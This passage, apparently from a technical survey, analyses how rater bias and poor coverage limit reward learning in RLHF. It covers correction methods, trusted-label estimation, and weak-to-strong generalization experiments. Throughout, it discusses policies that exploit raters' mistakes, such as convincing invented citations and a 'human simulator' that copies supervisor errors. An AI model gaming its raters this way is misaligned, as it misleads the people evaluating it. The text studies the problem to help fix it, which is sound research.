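At strength 1, the correction lowers quality by 0.5 if the reference policy's longer answers tend to be better, with a covariance of 0.5, and raises it by 0.5 if they tend to be worse, with a covariance of −0.5. The test set and all the scores on it are the same in both cases. A developer whose test answers come from the reference policy can reweight them to predict the outcome, but this becomes unreliable when the trained policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Poor coverage therefore affects the audit of a correction as well as the original reward.

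The way around the theorem is to run the optimization with and without the correction, then compare the two policies' answers for true quality and for every other bias the developer can think of. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence of this kind to rule out substitution. They also re-examined a published method for removing the correlation between reward and length. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to many prompts. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the *same* prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers. For three of them, the link with length was stronger than before the correction.

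### Giving unreliable judgments less weight

Instead of naming a feature of answers that raters overvalue, a developer can try to recognise the judgments that are likely to be wrong. Modelling what raters believed, as in the software-installation tasks, is one way to do this. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose a simpler one. They give each comparison its own rationality, $\rho$, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula:

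$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\rho\,(r(a) - r(b))}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

$D$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The rationality $\rho$ falls as $D$ rises, and $\theta$ and $k$ set where and how sharply it falls. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a choice with $D = 0.1$ gets a rationality of 0.98, and one with $D = 0.9$ gets 0.02. When $\rho$ is near zero, the formula predicts an even split whatever the rewards are, so the comparison has almost no effect on the fitted scores.

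The test used simulated raters instead of people. The researchers took two sets of questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to trigger cognitive biases, and paired a correct answer to each question with a biased one. The simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On CogBias, the larger set, a model with seven billion parameters answered 42.4% of the questions correctly before training on these preferences. Afterwards it answered about 1.7% correctly if training assigned every comparison the same rationality, and 67.6% if training used the judge's weights. Performance on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, barely changed. Results on the smaller set were similar, but it had only 21 test questions.

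A fixed rationality failed at every value they tried because it gives right and wrong labels equal weight. With three wrong labels for each right one, the fitted reward puts the correct answer ahead only if right labels get more than three times the weight of wrong ones. A judge that flagged whole questions as misleading, regardless of which answer the rater chose, would also give the labels equal weight. Gaikwad's flags for hard prompts have the same problem. Horter and colleagues' judge uses the rater's choice, so in effect it has to identify which of the two answers is wrong.

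The method depends on that assumption, and its gains closely tracked the judge's accuracy. For all 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method raised the rate of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed rationality. For the four types where the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point.

Horter and colleagues write that their system learned to avoid biases without "privileged information about the bias". This seems too generous. The judge supplied that information, and they also used 20 labelled examples of each of the 29 types of bias (about 580 trusted labels) to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong and reverse its verdicts there. After this step the judge identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time, so a developer might do as well by training on the judge's choices and ignoring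 the raters. The experiment did not test this, because its baselines used fixed or random weights.

The method looks most useful for errors that raters make but a judge can recognise, such as textbook fallacies. It helps much less when the judge and the raters find the same wrong answer convincing.

### Estimating the bias from trusted labels

Trusted labels make it possible to measure label bias without knowing its cause. Suppose ordinary raters judge 10,000 of a model's answers and accept 78% of them. The developer then draws another 200 answers at random and has both ordinary raters and careful experts judge each one. The raters accept 162 (81%), but only 132 are correct (66%). The raters therefore overstate the model's accuracy by about 15 points, and the corrected estimate is 63%:

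$$\underbrace{78\%}_{\text{raters, large sample}} - \;\big(\underbrace{81\%}_{\text{raters, small sample}} - \underbrace{66\%}_{\text{experts, small sample}}\big) = 63\%$$

Prediction-powered inference gives an estimate that is right on average however biased the raters are, provided the experts are right and the expert-labeled and rater-labeled samples come from the same source.

The developer could also ignore the raters and use the experts' 66%. The best estimate is a weighted average of that figure and the corrected one, with weights that depend on how closely the raters' verdicts track the experts'. If the raters accepted 126 of the 132 correct answers and 36 of the 68 wrong ones, the corrected figure gets about 61% of the weight and the estimate is 64%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 270 expert labels alone, so the 10,000 rater verdicts add about as much precision as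 70 more expert labels would.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that this poor exchange rate is hard to avoid. Their results concern a judge, human or machine, whose cheap verdicts stand in for true ones. The factor by which any number of cheap verdicts can stretch a sample of trusted labels is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \mathrm{corr}^2}$$

where corr is the correlation between the cheap and the true verdicts on the model's answers. They then show that the squared correlation cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Under that condition, cheap verdicts can at most double the value of the trusted labels.

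The theorem also assumes that both kinds of verdict are binary, that the developer samples answers at random, and that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the prompt. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for graded scores, but only for estimates made with prediction-powered inference.

False alarms limit how much a judge's verdicts can add to the trusted labels. Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time, and a judge catches every error but also rejects an equal number of correct answers. The judge agrees with the truth 99% of the time, but only half of the rejections are real errors, so the verdicts can at most multiply the effective number of trusted labels by just under two. Real judges also miss errors. In the earlier example, the user accepted 80 of 90 correct answers and 6 of 10 wrong ones, so the user's verdicts match the truth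 84% of the time. But their squared correlation with the truth is only 0.06, so even a million such verdicts would increase the effective number of trusted labels by only 7%.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, right-or-wrong verdicts from language models reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises from two to ten. Stratified sampling, which handles different kinds of prompt separately, rarely exceeded a factor of two for strong models.

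These results apply to measuring a model's average score. Training a reward model also requires knowing which answers raters overvalue. If the developer in the example divided the 200 trusted labels evenly among 20 kinds of answer, each bias estimate would rest on ten labels and have a margin of error of about 27 percentage points.

The bias also changes during training. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the false positive rate rose by 24 percentage points, so a correction the developer had estimated before training would have been much too small. Trusted labels need good coverage of the new policy's answers for the same reason ordinary labels do.

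A developer can still focus trusted comparisons on the places where the reward is wrong. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps a flawed reward and learns a correction to add to it. It compares the behaviour of a policy trained on the flawed reward with that of a reference policy, which helps to reveal the errors that training has exploited. The correction stays close to zero when the flawed reward already ranks a pair correctly. When the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour. In the A/B example, this would mean lowering B's score by about 1.5 points and leaving A's unchanged.

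On simulated control tasks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the simulated comparisons followed the true reward apart from random noise, so they were trusted labels. With comparisons from the raters in the A/B example, the method would adjust the reward towards $r_L$ instead.

### Helping raters to judge better

The most direct remedy is to give raters more time, better tools or help from another AI system, so that their judgments are less biased. Whether such help reduces false positives depends on what the raters see.

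In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong, and the researchers had deliberately made these errors plausible. Some participants had the full article, some the three most relevant paragraphs, and some a language model's explanation of the fact. Those with the paragraphs worked faster than those with the article and were about as accurate. Those with explanations also worked faster, but they accepted more of the facts and caught fewer errors. The researchers had told the explaining model to justify each fact, so the result applies more to one-sided explanations than to AI help in general.

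*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of helping crowd workers check sentences written by Google's Gemini, focusing on 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. Workers without help were right 69.3% of the time, and search results with quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. On the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, workers with the evidence were right 64.0% of the time and unassisted workers 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Workers who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted workers.

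In a later round, the workers had more practice and did better without help, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall. A developer who relies on assistance therefore has to keep measuring its effect, which again requires trusted labels.

### Pessimism with a measured bias

Widening the confidence set to allow for bias protected the policy in the A/B example, but the developer had to guess how wide to make it. With trusted labels, the developer can estimate the width instead.

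Suppose raters like B because of its invented citations, and they overvalue such answers by the same amount on many prompts. The ordinary labels are plentiful and put B ahead by 0.5 points. The developer pays experts to compare similar pairs of answers on other prompts, and they choose the answer without invented citations about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a true lead of one point for that answer. The estimated label bias is therefore 1.5 points, with a margin of error that depends on the number of expert comparisons.

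| Expert comparisons | 95% interval for the bias | 95% interval for B's true lead | What a pessimistic algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | unknown | Depends on the assumed bound |
| 10 | 0.1 to 2.9 | −2.4 to 0.4 | Stays with the reference policy |
| 50 | 0.9 to 2.1 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Moves towards A |

The interval now contains B's true lead of −1, and it narrows as expert comparisons are added. With ten expert comparisons, the bias might still be small enough for B to be the better answer, so the algorithm is cautious. With 50, it can safely give up B, even if the reference policy favoured it.

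The calculation assumes that the bias is the same on the prompts the experts saw and on those where the policy will exploit it. If training produces a new kind of convincing error, the old interval does not apply to it. The developer then needs new expert comparisons, or a fixed limit on how far the policy can move until they are collected.

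## Whether label bias or coverage limits systems more capable than their raters

A developer who can afford either additional ordinary labels or a few better ones needs to know whether estimation error or label bias is larger. Additional ordinary labels reduce only the estimation error, and only slowly when coverage is poor.

### Where the two errors are equal

Suppose the estimation error is $\sqrt{C/n}$, leaving out constants and the complexity of the reward class, and label bias adds a fixed $b$ to the shortfall in true quality. The two are equal when

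$$n = \frac{C}{b^2}$$

With a bias of 0.1, this is $100C$ comparisons.

| Coverage coefficient $C$ | Break-even if bias is 0.3 | Break-even if bias is 0.1 | Break-even if bias is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 250 (the file-rewriting policy) | 2,800 | 25,000 | 2.5 million |
| $e^{25}$, about 72 billion | 800 billion | 7 trillion | 720 trillion |

With a bias of 0.1, the total error at the break-even point is 0.2. Ten times as many labels reduce it to 0.13, and a hundred times as many to 0.11, so a developer well past this point gains little from collecting more ordinary labels.

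These numbers are only an illustration, since the omitted factors could make the break-even point many times larger and the bias may change with the policy. But the example shows why the question has no general answer. In this example, bias dominates after a thousand comparisons if coverage is good, but if coverage is very poor, no realistic dataset is large enough for bias to become the main problem.

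### Coverage in real training runs

The coefficient of $e^{25}$ comes from an early RLHF run at Anthropic. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites the run as one in which the trained policy's answers were on average more than $e^{25}$ times as probable under that policy as under the initial one. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the same project as reaching a KL divergence above 25. The two statements are consistent, because the average of a ratio is never smaller than $e$ raised to the average of its logarithm.

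Coverage can be even worse when one model writes the compared answers and another learns from them. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two chat models of different sizes from Google's Gemma family. They conclude that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios".

This may be too gloomy. A 200-token answer reaches a ratio of $e^{25}$ if each token becomes only about 13% more probable than before, and many of these changes concern wording that raters hardly care about. Ye and colleagues' own theorem uses a finer coefficient, like the one in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee, which can be small even when the probability ratio is very large. Developers also often train on answers from other models, and those answers would be nearly useless if the raw ratio were the right measure of coverage.

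So the 7 trillion comparisons are not a forecast, but coverage can still be the first limit a developer meets. Whether that happens with a pessimistic method depends on the coefficient of the comparator, which is the policy the developer hopes to match. The figure from the Anthropic run is relevant if that policy is about as far from the reference policy as the run's policy was.

Moving so far also removes the protection against bias, because the earlier bound on the rise in average bias grows with the square root of the trained policy's coefficient. When that coefficient is $e^{25}$, the bound is too loose to be useful.

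### Labelling the model's own answers

Developers can add to the original comparisons by training for a while, asking raters to compare the new model's answers, and repeating. Xiong and colleagues report that developers have typically done this about once a week. Meta's Llama 2 project started with 1.5 million existing comparisons and collected about 1.4 million new ones.

Xiong and colleagues analyse a version in which the current best policy writes one answer to each prompt and an exploring policy writes the other. The exploring policy looks for answers about which the reward model is uncertain, without moving too far from the best policy. For rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ features, the number of comparisons needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy is of order

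$$\frac{d^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the range of the rewards. The coverage of the original data has disappeared from the formula. With ten features, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, it gives about 250,000 comparisons, again leaving out constants and logarithms. This is a lot, but far fewer than 7 trillion.

The theorem assumes that the labels follow the true reward. This is also true in the experiments, because the same public reward model labelled the answers and served as the ground truth for judging the results. The experiments therefore test whether new labels improve coverage, but cannot reveal harm from label bias.

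New labels from human raters may even increase the bias, because the raters now see answers that training has shaped to win their approval, like those that misled the raters in Wen and colleagues' study. Repeated labelling can therefore make bias the main limit instead of coverage.

### Regular errors and tolerance for noise

There is a more general argument that label bias is the limit. People make systematic mistakes, such as trusting confident statements, and a capable learner can discover these from their choices. The best predictor of what raters will choose is therefore a model of the raters, including their mistakes, and maximising its predictions will push a policy towards situations where raters go wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) discusses this possibility under the name "human simulator", a model that answers as its human supervisor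 would instead of giving its own best prediction.

However, neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong, provided the errors are spread across the wrong answers. They can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for each correct one. Each of the ten digits gets about two of the random labels, so the right digit gets about three labels out of 21 and each wrong digit gets about two. If all twenty labels were instead the same wrong digit, the network would learn that digit.

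A better version of the reply is that perhaps the truth is simpler than the truth plus a list of human errors, so a network that favours simple explanations will learn the truth. The minimum description length principle gives a rough way to test this. Under this principle, a learner should choose the explanation with the smallest sum of length and misfit to the labels.

Suppose raters overvalue invented citations, this habit affects 2% of comparisons, and describing it takes an extra 30 nats (about 43 bits). In the A/B example, ignoring the raters' bias added 0.27 nats per comparison. At that rate, describing the habit saves as many nats as it takes after $30/(0.02 \times 0.27)$, or about 5,600 comparisons. If the same share of errors came from a thousand unrelated quirks that each took 30 nats to describe, describing any one of them would save that many only after 5.6 million comparisons.

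Real networks do not follow this principle exactly, but the calculation suggests both sides are partly right. A preference for simplicity protects well against scattered mistakes but much less against regular ones. Preference datasets with tens of thousands of comparisons are large enough for a model to learn the citation habit.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested the optimistic view by letting small models play the part of human raters. Their experiment had three steps:

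1. They trained a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

They then measured how much of the gap between teacher and ceiling the student had closed:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

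A student that scores 70% when its teacher scores 60% and its ceiling is 80% has recovered half the gap.

The students nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a GPT-2-level teacher. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the students recovered over 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their teachers, but almost nothing with the weakest teachers.

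The results were worst for reward modelling, the task closest to preference training. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Passing labels through a chain of gradually larger models helped in chess but not in reward modelling. Even recovering the whole gap would have left human bias in place, because the "correct" labels in this task were human preferences. The task measures how well a strong model can recover $r_L$ from a weak model's imitation of it.

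These experiments are three years old but remain useful because they directly compare random and systematic errors. Burns and colleagues extracted a list of features from a language model for a set of science questions. They trained a simple classifier on some of these features as the teacher, and another on all of them as the student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly.

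| Source of wrong labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Teacher whose mistakes the student can reproduce | Little better than the teacher |
| Random flips, with the same share of wrong labels | Much more accurate than the labels |
| The reproducible teacher, with random flips added | About as accurate as the teacher without the flips |

In the last case, the student removed the random noise and kept the systematic errors, as a reward model does when trained on unlimited comparisons.

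In another test, the researchers made the teacher's label trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every prompt. In that sentence, the speaker gave the label as a personal belief and asked what the model thought. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence term, it fell from about 80% to 5%, with a wide margin of error. This test is artificial, but chatbot users often state their beliefs in a prompt and then rate the answer.

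In the main language experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, which is evidence against the idea that capable models always learn their supervisors' errors. But the teachers were small language models, whose mistakes may be strange and hard to imitate. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably represent human behaviour well, which would make human errors easier to copy. They also note that the students had been trained on text by people who were good at the tasks, which may have made the relevant knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

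An experiment with images avoids the second problem. The student used visual features that another network had learned without labels, and the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The student reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. A model can therefore learn useful distinctions without human labels, then outperform a flawed teacher whose labels only name them.

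### Which errors the student inherits

Later theory explains why the results vary so much. Suppose the teacher's labels equal the truth plus an error $e$, and the student finds the closest match to the labels among the functions it can represent. For a linear student and squared error, $e$ splits into a part that the student can represent, $e_{\text{in}}$, and a part at right angles to everything it can represent, $e_{\text{out}}$. With unlimited data,

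$$\text{teacher's error} = \lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2$$

where $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits $e_{\text{in}}$ in full and filters out $e_{\text{out}}$, so it beats the teacher exactly when the filtered part is larger than $A$.

If the student can represent the truth, $A$ is zero and the student's gain equals its remaining disagreement with the teacher. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) proves that for other measures of error, including one used in classification, the gain is at least this disagreement. The student's class of functions must be convex, which it usually isn't for neural networks, so the paper also analyses mixtures of several output layers.

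This explanation is less reassuring than the experiments. The student improves on its teacher because it cannot represent some of its teacher's mistakes. A model that can recognise everything raters respond to, including an assertive tone and invented citations, lacks this protection. Greater capability may improve a model's knowledge of the truth but also widen the range of human errors it can learn.

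A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a case where the teacher's average error is 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers can arise if the teacher's error is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. A student that filters out the large error but inherits the small one has an error of $2 + 1 = 3$, while a student that does the reverse has an error of $2 + 4 = 6$, which is worse than its teacher's.

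Unlabelled data cannot be used to tell which case holds. In Li and Cai's example, each input consists of three coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to 1 or −1. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. A supervisor gives each input the label $2u + z + v$.

| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error after training |
|---|---|---|
| $u/2 + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| $-u/2 - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 |

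The inputs, the supervisor's labels and the trained student are identical in both cases, but training the student makes things worse in the first and better in the second. Without correct labels, no procedure can determine which will happen. Any rule for deciding must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

A few correct labels are enough to resolve this. Li and Cai prove that choosing the best weights for $m$ supervisors requires estimating at most $m - 1$ unknown quantities, however many features the student has. With three supervisors and labels whose average square is at most 1 for every input, 200 correct labels reduce the expected loss from choosing the wrong weights to at most 0.01. But these labels must include the kinds of input where the supervisors differ. A random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing a kind of input that makes up 1% of the data.

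The theory covers linear students with squared error, and all the experiments are synthetic. In one simulation, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 with structured errors and 0.70 with unstructured ones. Li and Cai leave open how large this difference is in practice. Fine-tuning a whole language model does not satisfy their assumptions, so the result that a few correct labels are enough may not carry over.

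Other theoretical work also separates noise from bias. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates towards zero to avoid fitting noise. A teacher that shrinks too little has learned some noise, and under suitable conditions a student can beat it by shrinking more. If the teacher shrinks too much, it understates every effect, and the student can never do better. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) derives a separate term in the student's error for spurious correlations, where an irrelevant feature accompanies the right answer. This term is smaller when the student represents the irrelevant features differently from its teacher.

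Pretraining can help by giving the student knowledge the teacher lacks. Moniri and Hassani analyse a student that learns the easy part of a task from its teacher and keeps what it already knows about the hard part. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models, assuming that the strong model already knows the relevant features and that the weak labels only bring them out.

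How much the student can add depends on how its knowledge differs from the teacher's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. It proposes that each knows things the other does not, and investigates this explanation with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. A language model that learned from human text may share its raters' misconceptions, which would leave it with less knowledge of its own to correct them.

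Some theoretical results are more encouraging. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) gives conditions under which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's. If the constants are near one, a teacher with an error of 0.1 can produce a student with an error of about 0.01. This rate matches a known lower bound, so it is the best possible in that setting. Under other conditions, the student does not improve at all. The teacher in this work makes errors because its network is too small, which is very different from a person being misled by a fluent answer.

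Another approach is to identify the labels worth learning from. *Trust Functions* (2026) does this using the teacher model's internal activations. It cites theory that students inherit their teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes. Developers can't read such activations in human raters, so an equivalent method would have to use other signs of reliability.

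### How longer training removes the advantage

Even a student that could correct its teacher may stop doing so if training continues. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, show how this can happen with a simplified model of images. Suppose the teacher recognises dogs only by their faces, while the student can also learn to recognise tails:

1. The teacher labels pictures with both a face and a tail correctly, because it recognises the face.
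2. From these pictures the student learns that tails also indicate dogs.
3. When a picture shows only a tail, the teacher guesses, but the student can now give the right answer.

Oh and colleagues prove that with enough data, the student's test error can come close to zero even though the student disagrees with many of its training labels. In their experiments, training until the student fitted every label brought its test error back to about the teacher's level.

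The teacher in this example guesses on the hard pictures, so its mistakes have no consistent direction. The proof does not cover a teacher that always labels pictures that show only a tail as cats. Such a teacher would give the student conflicting evidence from the start.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the student's error can differ from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Ordinary training reduces this disagreement, which leaves the student less room to improve on its teacher. The confidence term in Burns and colleagues' method counteracts this by encouraging the student to keep disagreeing.

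Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in large models. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and about 15 in the language tasks, but the researchers needed correct labels to find the peak.

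### Three meanings of "ceiling"

People who say that raters' errors put a ceiling on training can mean any of three limits: the raters' own accuracy, the policy the raters would rate highest, or the point where more training starts to lower true quality. These limits can differ widely.

Suppose that 80% of prompts are ordinary, and raters prefer the correct answer on these 80% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and raters prefer the wrong answer on these 62% of the time, as in the A/B example. Their overall accuracy is 72%. The reference policy correctly answers half the ordinary prompts and 99% of the misleading ones, because it rarely produces the convincing error. The developer knows $r_L$ exactly and trains with a KL penalty of strength $\eta$.

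| Training strength | Correct on ordinary prompts | Correct on misleading prompts | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% | 60% |
| 1 | 80% | 98% | 84% |
| 2 | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 93% | 98% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 40% | 88% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 0.4% | 80% |

Training combines many noisy judgments, so the model passes the raters' 72% accuracy long before it reaches its best result. With unlimited data and no KL penalty, training leads to the best policy by the raters' standard, which gives the answer they prefer on every prompt and is right 80% of the time. True quality peaks earlier, at about 98%, because the model learns right answers to ordinary prompts faster than it learns wrong answers to misleading ones.

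Coverage does not cause the decline. The trained policy's coefficient is about 1.9 at the peak and never exceeds 22, so even for the final policy the break-even formula with a bias of 0.1 gives only about 2,200 comparisons. The developer still cannot find the peak from the labels, because the average learned reward keeps rising throughout.

The peak is higher when the reference policy makes the convincing errors less often. If it answered only half the misleading prompts correctly, accuracy would never exceed about 82%. Harder tasks could increase the share of misleading prompts. If that share rose to 40%, the best policy by the raters' standard would be right only 60% of the time.

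These ceilings do not apply to what a model learns from other sources, such as programs that check its answers. Pretraining can also make the reference policy more accurate than the raters before anyone compares its answers.

A model more capable than its raters can gain less from their ratings, and lose more, than a weaker model can. If a reference policy is right 95% of the time on both kinds of prompt, the same ratings can raise its accuracy to about 97.5% at a training strength of 1.5. Increasing the strength further lowers accuracy below 95% and eventually to 80%.
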